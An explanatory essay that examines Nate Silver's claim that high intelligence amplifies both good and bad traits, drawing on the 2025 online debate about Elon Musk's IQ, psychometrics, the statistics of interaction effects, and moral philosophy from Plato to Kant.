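# Does high intelligence amplify a person's good and bad traits alike?

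## Nate Silver's claim and the terms needed to test it

The force-multiplier claim is the idea that higher general intelligence enlarges the effects of a person's other traits, good and bad alike. It would help a diligent person get more done, for example, but would also lead a reckless person to do more damage. Nate Silver, an American statistician who became known for forecasting elections and writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin, gave the idea its current wording in a single sentence in February 2025, during an argument on the social network X about Elon Musk's intelligence. Psychologists have spent decades studying the underlying question of how mental ability and personality combine to shape behavior. Their evidence comes mostly from people who have taken tests, whereas Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has never published a score.

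### The exchange on X

Seth Abramson, an attorney and journalist working on a biography of Musk, began the argument. According to TheWrap's *Author of Upcoming Elon Musk Biography Says ‘There Is No Evidence’*, he wrote that he would put Musk's IQ between 100 and 110, which is average or slightly above, and that there was no evidence in Musk's life of a higher one. The post spread widely, and the next day Abramson complained on X that Silver still took the Great Man theory seriously. That theory, a nineteenth-century view associated with the writer Thomas Carlyle, is that exceptional individuals drive history. Abramson also said that he did not think much of IQ as a measure and had raised it only because Musk's admirers treat it as proof of his intelligence.

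Manning quotes Silver's side in *The broken people breaking our country*, a newspaper column hostile to Musk. Silver asked how a competent historian could fail to see that major events are the work of "high IQ, high-agency people who are bad and/or flawed and/or dangerous". ("High-agency" is slang for people who act on their own initiative and get things done.) Silver said the better view was that "high IQs serve as a force multiplier for both positive and negative traits". "Force multiplier" is a military term for something that lets the same troops achieve more, such as radar or good logistics.

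The journalist Amanda Hess (2025) reports in her New York Times article *What Is Elon Musk's I.Q.?* that Silver guessed Musk was "probably even a 'genius'" and offered the force-multiplier idea to explain why Musk might not always look like one.

In Manning's quotation, the claim explains why some people have enormous effects, many of them bad. That requires only that intelligence make the results of a flaw bigger. In Hess's account, the claim explains why a very intelligent person can look foolish. This is harder to explain, because avoiding foolish conduct is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Intelligence would have to worsen the flaw more than it helps correct it. Silver's mention of agency complicates the first explanation too. Agency is itself a trait, and if the people who shape history have a great deal of it, their effects might be due more to agency than to IQ.

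Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the puzzle before Silver did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a 2015 biography of Musk, he called Musk a paradox because his rockets and fortune suggest a smart man with good business judgement, yet he picks needless fights with regulators and files lawsuits he cannot win.

Silver has also written about uneven intelligence in machines. In *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*, Silver (2025) recalls how badly ChatGPT played poker and how he came to expect that artificial intelligence would for a while be "spiky", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others. People sometimes explain the foolishness of brilliant people in the same way, but this is different from the force-multiplier claim. A spiky mind blunders at tasks where it lacks ability. Under the force-multiplier claim, the person has plenty of ability, and the blunder comes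 from the trait it amplifies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Silver described another explanation that doesn't involve IQ, which is that people become overconfident after a run of winning bets.

### The replies

In Noahpinion's *Only fools think Elon is incompetent*, the economics commentator Noah Smith disputed Abramson's figure. He cited a report by the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk scored high on the SAT, the American college-admission test. Smith also rejected Silver's explanation. He thought Musk's achievements had little to do with IQ and came from finding good managers and engineers, persuading them to join and work extremely hard, promoting the best and firing the worst, and raising money on good terms. He doubted that the highest-IQ mathematicians alive could have built SpaceX, even with unlimited funds.

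Smith cited in support a 2023 study by Keuschnigg and colleagues, who compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military conscripts. Average scores rose with wages over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at a score that only about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Smith describes this as a plateau at high levels of wealth, although the study measured wages. The study is good evidence that very high pay does not require very high ability, but it is weaker evidence about Silver's claim. Intelligence could act as a force multiplier even if top earners had merely good scores, as long as drive or salesmanship raised earnings more for the abler among them. Average scores at each level of pay cannot show whether this happened.

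Hess objected to the number itself, writing that public talk about Musk's IQ does not concern his score on any test. El Cronista's *Elon Musk no es tan inteligente como dicen*, a Spanish-language report on her article, gives her argument that commentators infer his IQ from his success, wealth, life story and manner, then use it to explain his rise. An IQ inferred this way cannot also be evidence that IQ multiplied anything. Abramson's low figure has the same defect, since he also inferred it from a biography. The published guesses Hess collected run from 100 to 155, and the highest traces back to what she calls a junk website.

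El Cronista also attributes to Hess the more sweeping view that IQ tests reflect social and economic structures and measure little beyond test-taking skill. If that were so, there would be no multiplier to look for. The journalist Jesse Singal gives a fairer account of the research in The Dispatch's *Elon Musk's IQ Is Irrelevant*. He writes that the tests predict performance in school and in many jobs reasonably well, with plenty of exceptions, but are almost no help in predicting who will become a good dancer or chef.

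Singal's own complaint was that intelligence tests leave out a trait of character he calls epistemic humility, the capacity to know what one does not know. The tests cover things like vocabulary, rotating shapes mentally and finding patterns in number series. He blamed a lack of epistemic humility for the blunders of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort Musk led in the Trump administration, which once announced an $8 billion saving on a contract worth $8 million. He also objected to Smith's assumption that a talent for building companies carries over to government.

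This contradicts Silver less than it seems to, because a lack of humility is the sort of negative trait he might have had in mind. They disagree about whether the same arrogance would have done less harm in a less intelligent man holding the same office. Singal thinks IQ has little to do with it, though he allows that people with higher IQs are probably better, on average, at understanding their own limits. That would make arrogance rarer among intelligent people, but it could still do more harm in those who have it.

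### General intelligence and IQ

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects with little obvious in common. The pattern has turned up in almost every large set of mental tests since. Spearman proposed that each score mixes something general, which he called *g*, with something specific to the test:

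$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + s_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a person's score on test $j$, $\lambda_j$ (the test's "loading") is how strongly that test reflects *g*, and $s_j$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck on the day. If two tests share only *g*, the correlation between them (how closely their scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1) equals the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers start with the correlations and solve for the loadings, so they infer general intelligence from a pattern in scores. The pattern does not establish its own cause, which might be one property of the brain or several abilities that help each other develop. The force-multiplier claim is compatible with either, since it requires only that people differ in some general level of ability.

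IQ is a score that estimates that level. Test publishers give the test to a large sample of people, compare each later test-taker with people of the same age in that sample, and convert the result to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. Scores follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two SDs above average, and about one in 740 scores above 145. Psychologists have no agreed score for genius. Manning's column puts the line at 130, while Singal considers the mid-130s too low.

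IQ tests are among the most reliable instruments in psychology, but they are most precise near the middle of the scale. If a test has a reliability of 0.95, then 95 per cent of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people. The typical error is $15\sqrt{1-0.95}$, or a little over three points, and a 95 per cent margin is about seven points in each direction. The margin is wider near the top because few questions are hard enough to separate one excellent test-taker from another, so a single slip or lucky guess changes the score more. A comparison group of 2,000 people will also contain, on average, fewer than three who score above 145, so the difference between 145 and 155 is largely extrapolated.

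IQ estimates from other tests are even rougher. If an admission test correlated with IQ at 0.8, people who scored two SDs above average on it would average 1.6 SDs above on the IQ test, which is 124 rather than 130. About a third of them would score more than nine points above or below 124.

All this limits how well research can test Silver's claim, which concerns *high* IQs. A random sample of 1,000 adults includes about 23 people with IQs above 130. A study of that size can show fairly well whether a trait matters more at an IQ of 115 than at 85. If the multiplying effect began only among the top one in a thousand people, most studies would miss it.

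### Personality traits, the Big Five and the Dark Triad

Psychologists use "personality trait" to mean a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways across many situations. Traits vary in degree, so a person high in anxiety gets anxious more often and more easily than most people, but not all the time. Researchers usually measure traits with questionnaires completed by the person or by someone who knows them well. These ratings are cruder than IQ scores because people can flatter themselves and because raters differ in whom they compare the person with.

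The most widely used scheme is the Big Five. Researchers arrived at it by collecting the words and phrases people use to describe one another and looking for correlations among them, much as Spearman did with marks.

| Trait | What a high scorer tends to be like |
|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to ideas and art |
| Conscientiousness | organised, persistent, self-controlled |
| Extraversion | sociable, assertive, energetic |
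| Agreeableness | considerate, trusting, cooperative |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry, anger and low mood |

General intelligence is not one of the five traits, though some openness questionnaires include items that come close to measuring it. None of the five is always good or always bad. Low agreeableness can help a manager who has to fire a friend, but it can also ruin that manager's marriage.

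Researchers often use the Dark Triad to study traits that are more plainly bad. Narcissism is a grandiose view of oneself combined with a sense of entitlement. Machiavellianism is a cynical and calculating readiness to manipulate others. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. Studies of the Dark Triad mostly look at ordinary people who have more or less of each trait, so a high score is not a diagnosis. The three traits overlap considerably, and people who score high on any of them tend to score low on agreeableness.

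### What "trait" might mean in Silver's sentence

Silver was writing a post on X, and people use "traits" more loosely in everyday speech than psychologists do. The word could include nearly any lasting characteristic of a person, and the claim's plausibility depends on which characteristics are counted.

The trait may be a goal, such as wanting power over other people. Intelligence helps people find ways to achieve their goals, so an intelligent person with a harmful goal will tend to do more harm. This version of the claim is easy to accept, partly because it nearly follows from what intelligence is, but for the same reason we learn little about personality from it.

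Habits are less straightforward. Someone who works late every night probably gets more out of those hours if they are intelligent. But if someone answers every insult in public, intelligence might make their replies sharper, or it might help them see the harm this does and stop.

Saying that IQ multiplies a person's skills risks counting intelligence twice. The abilities on Smith's list, such as judging engineers or negotiating with lenders, may partly result from applying intelligence over many years.

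Weaknesses, such as a bad temper or Singal's missing humility, matter most for the puzzle of the brilliant fool, and they are also where intuition helps least. Intelligence can help a person reach a position where a weakness does more damage, and find better excuses for it. It can also help the person notice the weakness and work around it.

Silver's sentence is also ambiguous about what intelligence multiplies. He might have meant that intelligence makes the traits themselves stronger, so that clever people are more extreme in character than everyone else. Or he might have meant that intelligence leaves the traits unchanged but makes their consequences larger. An intelligent person could be exactly as anxious as the average person and still be harmed more or less by that anxiety. The force-multiplier claim, as defined at the start, concerns the consequences. Testing it requires choosing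 a particular trait and outcome, such as conscientiousness and school grades, and checking whether the link between them is stronger among people with higher intelligence scores.

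## What it means for intelligence to multiply a trait

Psychologists usually test a claim like Silver's with a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several characteristics at once. To allow for multiplication, they add a term in which intelligence and the trait are multiplied together:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b\,g + c\,T + d\,(g \times T)$$

Here $g$ is general intelligence and $T$ is the trait, both measured in SDs above or below average. Suppose the trait is diligence and the outcome is a mark out of 100 for a year's work. Then $a$ is the predicted mark of someone average in both, say 60. The coefficient $b$ is how many points one more SD of intelligence adds for someone of average diligence, say 2, and $c$ is how many points one more SD of diligence adds for someone of average intelligence, say 3. Actual marks differ from these predictions because other things affect them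 too.

The last coefficient, $d$, is the interaction. Regrouping the terms makes its role easier to see:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b\,g + (c + d\,g)\,T$$

The term in brackets is the effect of one more SD of the trait at a given level of intelligence. If $d$ is 1, one more SD of diligence adds 2 points at an IQ of 85, 3 at 100, 4 at 115 and 5 at 130.

### Amplification, buffering and additive effects

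Recklessness lowers the mark, so its $c$ is negative, say −3. For recklessness to do more damage at higher intelligence, $d$ must be negative too. If $d$ is −1, recklessness lowers the mark by 3 points at an IQ of 100 and by 5 at 130. In general, a trait matters more as intelligence rises if $d$ has the same sign as $c$, which is called amplification. If the signs differ, the trait matters less as intelligence rises, which is called buffering. If $d$ is zero, the effects are additive and the trait matters equally at every level of intelligence.

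Silver's claim covers both good and bad traits, so testing it requires at least one of each. The table shows how many points one more SD of each trait adds or subtracts under four patterns.

| Pattern | Diligence at IQ 70 / 100 / 130 | Recklessness at IQ 70 / 100 / 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Both amplified (Silver's claim) | +1 / +3 / +5 | −1 / −3 / −5 |
| Both buffered | +5 / +3 / +1 | −5 / −3 / −1 |
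| Additive effects | +3 / +3 / +3 | −3 / −3 / −3 |
| Diligence amplified, recklessness buffered | +1 / +3 / +5 | −5 / −3 / −1 |

The bottom row is what we would expect if intelligence were simply useful: intelligent people would get more out of their diligence and limit the harm from their recklessness. A researcher who studied only diligence could not distinguish this pattern from the force-multiplier claim. Intelligence may in fact buffer some weaknesses. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (Kulikowski and Ganzach, 2024) cites a study in which neuroticism was associated with worse performance only among people of lower ability.

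The product term is also symmetrical. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, point out that either variable can be regarded as modifying the other. Data that fit "intelligence multiplies diligence" therefore fit "diligence multiplies intelligence" equally well. If the trait is agency, which Silver also mentioned, we couldn't tell from the equation whether agency or IQ was the multiplier.

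### When a flaw turns intelligence into a disadvantage

The terms can also be grouped around intelligence, which gives its effect as $b + d\,T$. In the recklessness example, one more SD of intelligence adds 2 points, minus one for every SD of recklessness above average. That is 2 points for a person of average recklessness, 1 point for someone one SD above average, and nothing at two SDs. Beyond two SDs, more intelligence lowers the mark.

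Ordinary amplification is enough to explain why a brilliant but reckless person does so much worse than equally brilliant people. Explaining why such a person does worse than duller people who are just as reckless requires a crossover, meaning that intelligence helps people who lack the flaw and hurts people who have enough of it.

### Two claims that are easily mistaken for it

Intelligent people might have better or worse traits than other people. That would be a correlation between $g$ and $T$, which can exist even when $d$ is zero. If people with IQs of 130 were half an SD less reckless than average, they would gain 1.5 points from the difference, even though recklessness harmed each of them just as much as it harmed anyone else.

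Intelligence might also change outcomes by itself, and the $b$ term represents this effect. Evidence that intelligent people earn more or get better marks is mostly evidence about $b$, and a large $b$ is compatible with any row of the table.

However, a correlation between intelligence and a trait can make the two appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the benefits of intelligence accelerate, so that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 helps more than going from 100 to 115. If intelligent people also tend to be more open to ideas, $g \times T$ will largely track $g^2$. In a regression without a $g^2$ term, the acceleration may then show up as an interaction between intelligence and openness.

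### More varied outcomes among the intelligent

If intelligence amplifies good and bad traits alike, intelligent people's outcomes should differ more from one another. Suppose diligence and recklessness are unrelated, both are amplified as in the top row of the table, and everything else scatters marks with an SD of 4 points. Among people with the same level of $g$, the variance of marks (the square of their SD) is then

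$$(3+g)^2 + (3+g)^2 + 4^2$$

The standard deviation of marks is about 4.2 points at an IQ of 70, 5.8 at 100 and 8.1 at 130. It would be 5.8 at every IQ if the effects were additive, and it would shrink as IQ rose if intelligence weakened the effects of both traits.

A wider spread of outcomes is only weak evidence for the claim, since it has other possible causes. For example, intelligent people might enter a wider range of careers or vary more in the traits themselves. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, recommend modelling the spread directly when a theory makes predictions about it, using one equation for the average outcome and another for the spread around it.

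Rohrer and Arslan also warn against comparing correlations between groups, because a correlation depends on the scatter in the data as well as on the size of the effect. In an invented example, they describe a company trial in which working from home raises parents' productivity more than other employees'. The correlation is the same in both groups because parents' productivity also varies more for other reasons, such as lost sleep. Similarly, a researcher who compared the correlation between diligence and marks among high and low scorers on an IQ test could miss amplification among the high scorers if their outcomes were harder to predict in general.

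### How the answer depends on the scale

Suppose a person's output follows this rule:

$$\text{output} = 10 \cdot e^{\,0.3g + 0.2T}$$

At average intelligence, moving diligence from one SD below average to one SD above raises output from 8.2 units to 12.2, a gain of 4.0. At an IQ of 130, the same move raises it from 14.9 to 22.3, a gain of about 7.3. By this measure intelligence amplifies diligence considerably. But taking logarithms of both sides gives

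$$\log(\text{output}) = \log 10 + 0.3g + 0.2T$$

which has no product term at all. The gain in logarithms is 0.4 in both cases, or 49 per cent more output. The same rule therefore shows amplification in units and additive effects in logarithms, and no further data could settle which description is correct.

The same is true of a bad trait. If recklessness has a coefficient of −0.2 in the rule, raising it from one SD below average to one SD above lowers output by 4.0 units for a person of average intelligence and by about 7.3 for a person with an IQ of 130, which is a third of output in both cases. The force-multiplier claim then holds in units for good and bad traits alike, but only because the more intelligent person has more output to gain or lose. Several theories of genius assume this kind of multiplication.

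*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates the general problem with an imagined memory experiment, in which the share of items that people recall falls faster in one condition than in another. People may not be forgetting faster in that condition, because the share recalled is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, and nobody knows the exact relation between the two. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating them. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

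Loftus showed that when researchers compare two levels of one variable at two levels of another, and know only that their measure rises with what they want to measure, they can rely only on crossover interactions, where the order of the groups changes. If intelligent people do better than others when careful and worse when reckless, stretching or squeezing the scale can't change that. The strong explanation of the brilliant fool would therefore hold after a change of scale, whereas ordinary amplification might disappear.

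Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use driving to show how an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40, but only about 14 if it was 60. When Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 psychology students and academics a graph of an interaction that a change of scale would remove, only four recognised the problem. They also classified 66 interactions published in one journal in 2008 and judged that only four were certain to survive a change of scale.

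The right scale depends on the purpose. Rohrer and Arslan illustrate this with simulated data on a mentoring scheme meant to reduce quitting. The scheme cuts the chance of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site workers. The benefit is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger among remote workers as a proportion (76 per cent against 30). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should spend its mentoring budget on site. If it wants to know which group's attitude to the job changes more with mentoring, it needs a different scale and may reach the opposite answer.

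The effect of hard work on earnings can be measured in dollars or as a proportion. An investor choosing whom to back cares about dollars, and hard work may well add more dollars to a genius's earnings than to anyone else's. Economists often analyse the logarithm of earnings, which measures proportional differences, partly because an extra $10,000 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Finding no interaction between intelligence and hard work in log earnings does not show that hard work adds the same number of dollars at every level of intelligence.

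Harm is different because the count usually matters in itself. A logarithmic scale is a poor guide to how bad harm is, because it treats a rise from one death to ten the same as a rise from 100 to 1,000. If callousness makes every official's decisions 50 per cent more harmful, the callous official with the largest department does the most extra damage. Intelligence could amplify harm in this sense just by helping people get promoted, without changing how callousness affects their decisions. This supports Silver's point, which was about history, where total harm is the natural measure, but it would tell us little about how intelligence and callousness combine in a person's thinking.

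School marks have no natural unit, and they also have a ceiling. A brilliant student who scores 97 without much effort can gain almost nothing from diligence, while an average student might gain 15 marks. This looks like buffering even if both students learn equally much from being diligent. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulated data, a ceiling on the outcome produced a spurious interaction, which disappeared once they treated top scores as meaning "at least this high".

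### Why interactions are hard to detect

The interactions that researchers do find are usually small. Their size is often reported as ΔR², the extra share of the differences between people that the equation explains once it includes the product term. McClelland and Judd cite reviews that put this at about 1 to 3 per cent in field studies, which observe people as they are instead of assigning them to conditions. Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues (2005), in *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables*, examined 261 tests published over 30 years in three journals of applied psychology and management. They found a median *f*² of 0.002. This related measure divides the variance that the interaction explains by the variance that remains unexplained. The tests compared groups, such as men and women, so the figure is only a rough guide to what intelligence might do.

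In the example of marks for a year's work, an *f*² of 0.002 would mean that $d$ is about 0.18. One more SD of diligence would be worth 3.4 points at an IQ of 130 instead of 3. A study would need about 3,900 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. If the multiplier were stronger, with $d$ at 1 as in the table, about 125 people would be enough.

The best-known rule of thumb comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), he imagined a treatment given to half the people in a study, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. Estimating the average effect means comparing two halves of the sample. Estimating the interaction means comparing the effect in men with the effect in women, which is a difference between two differences, each based on half as many people. If $N$ is the number of people and $\sigma$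 is the SD of the outcome within each group, the standard errors (the typical errors of the estimates) are

$$\text{average effect: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Gelman then assumed that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Since its error is also twice as large, the interaction is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs 4², or 16, times as many people to make up for this. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect would have about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction. The estimates of the interaction that did reach statistical significance would average more than three times the true value.

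The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman explained in a 2023 follow-up to the post. In his standard case, the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other. If the effects are 30 and 10, the factor is 4, and if they are 40 and 0, detecting the interaction takes no more people than detecting the average effect. For regressions, Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, gives a factor of 4 if the interaction is half the size of the main effect and 16 if it is a quarter. The two rules agree once intelligence is measured in SDs. Gelman's standard case is like a trait worth 5 points at an IQ of 115 and 3 at 85, so $c$ is 4 and $d$ is 1.

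These calculations assume perfect measurement. Multiplying an IQ score by a questionnaire score compounds the errors in both. When the two scores are unrelated, the reliability of their product is roughly the product of their reliabilities. A full IQ test with a reliability of 0.95 and a good questionnaire at 0.80 give a product with a reliability of 0.76. Large surveys often use short tests, and if both reliabilities are 0.70, the product's reliability falls to 0.49. The interaction then explains only about half as much variance as it would with perfect measurement, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it.

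Another problem is that few people are extreme in both respects. If intelligence and diligence are unrelated, only about one person in 1,900 is more than two SDs above average in both, yet a multiplier would show most clearly in these people. McClelland and Judd simulated experiments and field studies with the same true interaction, 100 participants each and equally noisy outcomes. The experiments placed everyone at a high or low extreme of each variable, while in the field studies most people were near the middle. The experiments detected the interaction 74 per cent of the time and the field studies 9 per cent. Researchers can't assign people to high or low intelligence, so studies of Silver's claim will resemble the field studies unless they deliberately recruit people from the extremes.

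University samples make interactions even harder to detect because students' IQs vary less than those of the general population, a problem called range restriction. If the standard deviation of IQ in a student sample is 10 points instead of 15, the study needs more than twice as many participants to detect the same interaction.

Few studies have been large enough to detect an interaction reliably. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, examined 159 recent studies from leading psychology journals and estimated that the median study had an 18 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, report the sample sizes that Sommet and colleagues recommend for an 80 per cent chance: 256 people if the effect reverses between groups, 1,024 if it disappears in one group,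 and 5,575 if it only weakens, which is the case closest to ordinary amplification. Schweizer and Köppel caution that these figures depend on assumptions about the size of typical interactions, and that studies need far fewer people to detect large or reversing ones.

In an analysis of 131 attempts to repeat published experiments, 8 of 41 interactions held up, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, helps explain the difference. Suppose one in five of the interactions that psychologists propose is real, and they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive on each of the others. If they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each real interaction, 80 per cent of their positive results will be true, but if that chance is 18 per cent, fewer than half will be.

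Some reported interactions were never properly tested. The statistics blog Data Colada describes a common mistake in which researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in another, then conclude that the two effects differ. For instance, a study might find that conscientiousness significantly predicts income among people with high IQs but falls just short of significance among the rest, even if the two effects are almost identical.

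Psychologists disagree about what decades of weak results mean. Aguinis and colleagues think that small samples, measurement error and similar problems probably led researchers to discard many correct hypotheses. *Mend It or End It* (2019) accepts the weak results and argues that interactions have limited value for explaining behavior. Each view could be right about different traits, and a failure to find an interaction is stronger evidence against one when the study is more precise. If the study of marks had 300 participants and estimated $d$ at exactly zero, one more SD of diligence could still plausibly add anywhere from 2 to 4 points at an IQ of 130. With 10,000 participants, the range would narrow to between 2.8 and 3.2.

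## The philosophical argument that cleverness serves good and bad ends equally

More than two thousand years before psychologists could test for an interaction, philosophers argued that ability makes good people more useful and bad people more dangerous. They wrote mostly about people's goals, so their argument applies most directly to the version of Silver's claim in which the trait is a goal. It gives much less support to the claim about weaknesses such as carelessness, and for some weaknesses it suggests the opposite.

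### The oldest versions

The earliest full version of the argument is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates, the main speaker, explains why most people with a gift for philosophy turn out badly. He argues that the more vigorous a plant or animal is, the further it falls short of its potential when it lacks the right food, season or place. In the same way, the most gifted souls become worse than others when they are badly educated. Great crimes, he says, come from strong natures ruined by upbringing, while a weak nature never does anything great, whether good or evil.

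Socrates also describes how a gifted boy in a great city is ruined. The boy takes the lead among his friends, and relatives and fellow citizens who hope to use him when he is older flatter him until he thinks himself fit to run the affairs of Greeks and foreigners alike. If someone then tells him gently that he lacks sense and must work hard to get it, he doesn't listen. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, thought Plato probably had in mind Alcibiades, the brilliant Athenian who urged his city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily and then defected to its enemy, Sparta.

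Plato makes one claim about traits and another about consequences. The first is that gifted people who are raised badly develop worse characters than ordinary people do. The second is that gifted people have larger effects whatever their character, and only this is the force-multiplier claim. Plato lists the gifts as quickness in learning, memory, courage and magnificence, so intelligence is one of several gifts that act together, much as Silver's post paired IQ with agency.

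Later in the dialogue, Socrates considers intelligence on its own. He asks his companion whether he has noticed how keenly people who are said to be bad but clever see whatever interests them. Their sight is excellent, but they use it for bad purposes, so the sharper it is, the more harm they do. If their upbringing had turned them toward better things, they would have seen those just as clearly.

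Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, defined cleverness as the power to do whatever leads to a goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is mere smartness if the goal is bad. He distinguished it from practical wisdom, or good judgment about how to live, which requires both cleverness and a good character, because wickedness makes people misjudge which goals are worth having.

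In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant extended the point to qualities that people usually count as virtues. He held that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and perseverance can do great harm in someone whose will is bad, and so can self-control, since "the coolness of a villain" makes him more dangerous and more abominable. This complicates Silver's division of traits into positive and negative. A hard-working swindler does more damage than a lazy one, so perseverance is itself a multiplier, and whether it counts as a positive trait depends on the person's goal.

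Martin Luther King Jr. (1947) applied the argument to schooling in *The Purpose of Education*, written while he was a student at Morehouse College. He wanted education to make people efficient and teach them to weigh evidence, but he warned that the most dangerous criminal might be "the man gifted with reason, but with no morals". His example was Eugene Talmadge, a segregationist governor of Georgia who had recently died. King thought Talmadge had one of the better minds in the country and noted that he belonged to Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society, yet Talmadge maintained that King was an inferior being.

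### The argument step by step

These texts share an argument, although none of them sets it out in this form:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to ends.
2. More skill brings a person's ends about more fully.
3. Intelligence does not itself choose the ends.
4. Therefore intelligence enlarges the effects of good and bad ends alike.

Kant illustrates the argument with a doctor and a poisoner. The doctor follows instructions for making a patient healthy, and the poisoner follows instructions for making sure that someone dies. The two sets of instructions are equally good as instructions, because each achieves its purpose perfectly.

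Some invented numbers show what the argument implies. Suppose a person of average intelligence achieves 40 per cent of what they set out to do, and each additional SD of intelligence adds 10 percentage points. Someone whose goal would do 100 units of good if fully achieved then does 40 units of good at an IQ of 100 and 60 at 130. Someone whose goal would do 100 units of harm does 40 units of harm at an IQ of 100 and 60 at 130. If $v$ is the value of the goal, positive or negative, then

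$$\text{outcome} = (0.4 + 0.1\,g)\,v = 0.4\,v + 0.1\,(g \times v)$$

This is the earlier regression with $v$ as the trait and no separate term for intelligence, because intelligence has no value of its own here. Intelligence makes the outcome better when the goal is good and worse when the goal is bad. Because its effect reverses direction, the interaction is a crossover and would remain under the changes of scale that can make ordinary amplification disappear.

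### Whether intelligence helps people get what they want

Aristotle defined cleverness as skill at reaching goals, whereas IQ is only a test score. He noticed that people can have intellectual brilliance without practical skill, and the reverse. He reports that the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras had a reputation for knowing remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves. Young people can become excellent mathematicians, but practical wisdom takes longer because it depends on experience of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will be less use to a sick person than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome.

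The argument therefore applies to IQ only to the extent that IQ correlates with skill at getting things done. If the correlation were 0.5, people two standard deviations above average in IQ would be, on average, only one standard deviation above average in that skill.

Skill at finding the means to an end helps more with some ends than with others. Embezzling from a bank for ten years takes a lot of cleverness, while kicking a dog takes none. We should expect intelligence to amplify bad ends most when the harm is difficult to do.

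Cleverness may be less useful for pursuing happiness. Kant observed that the more deliberately people with cultivated minds pursue enjoyment, the less satisfaction they find, and that some end up envying those who live by instinct. He thought this was partly because nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. Someone who wishes for greater insight, for example, might get only a clearer view of evils they cannot avoid. Kant offered no evidence beyond his own observation, and he was using it to argue that nature gave us reason for some purpose other than happiness. Still, it is hard to see how skill at finding means could help much when the end is this vague.

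People also have several goals at once, and success at one can ruin the others. Aristotle says that a clever bad man will calculate correctly and get what he sets out to get, but that it will be a great evil for him. This would explain why some brilliant people look foolish. A company founder who is determined to win every public quarrel might win them all and drive away his customers. He looks stupid to anyone who assumes that his goal was to run the company well, although his intelligence served the goal he was actually pursuing.

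Sometimes intelligence leads a selfish person to behave better. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same as everyone else because fixed prices are good for business. An equally selfish but less intelligent shopkeeper might cheat the child and lose customers in the neighbourhood. The argument is therefore most convincing where clever people can escape the consequences of what they do.

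### Whether intelligence improves the ends

The most disputed premise is that intelligence does not determine a person's ends. Plato seems to deny it when he has Socrates argue that someone who truly loves knowledge will hate falsehood, and that a just and temperate character goes with the love of truth. Aristotle seems to deny it too, since he thought nobody could be practically wise without being good.

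Both, however, were describing wisdom, which they distinguished from a quick mind. The clever rogues in the *Republic* see very well but still do harm. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, virtue gives people the right goals and practical wisdom leads them to the right means. Scholars still disagree about how far Aristotle thought reason could also help choose the goals. Either way, a high IQ score would not show that a person had the kind of wisdom that improves their goals.

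Kant gives reasoning a more direct role in correcting people's plans. He imagines a person in trouble who considers making a promise he does not intend to keep. Whether this is prudent depends on whether he will be found out. To learn whether it is right, he should ask if he could want everyone in trouble to make false promises. Whatever he hopes to gain, he could not want this, because nobody would then believe a promise and his own would get him nothing.

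The test takes some reasoning, but Kant insists that it takes no "far-reaching penetration" and that people with little experience of the world can apply it. If he is right, a person of ordinary intelligence can see as clearly as a genius that the promise is wrong. Reasoning would correct people's plans, but *high* intelligence, which is what Silver's claim is about, would add little. The villain Kant describes lacks the will to act on the result of his reasoning, though he may reason perfectly well.

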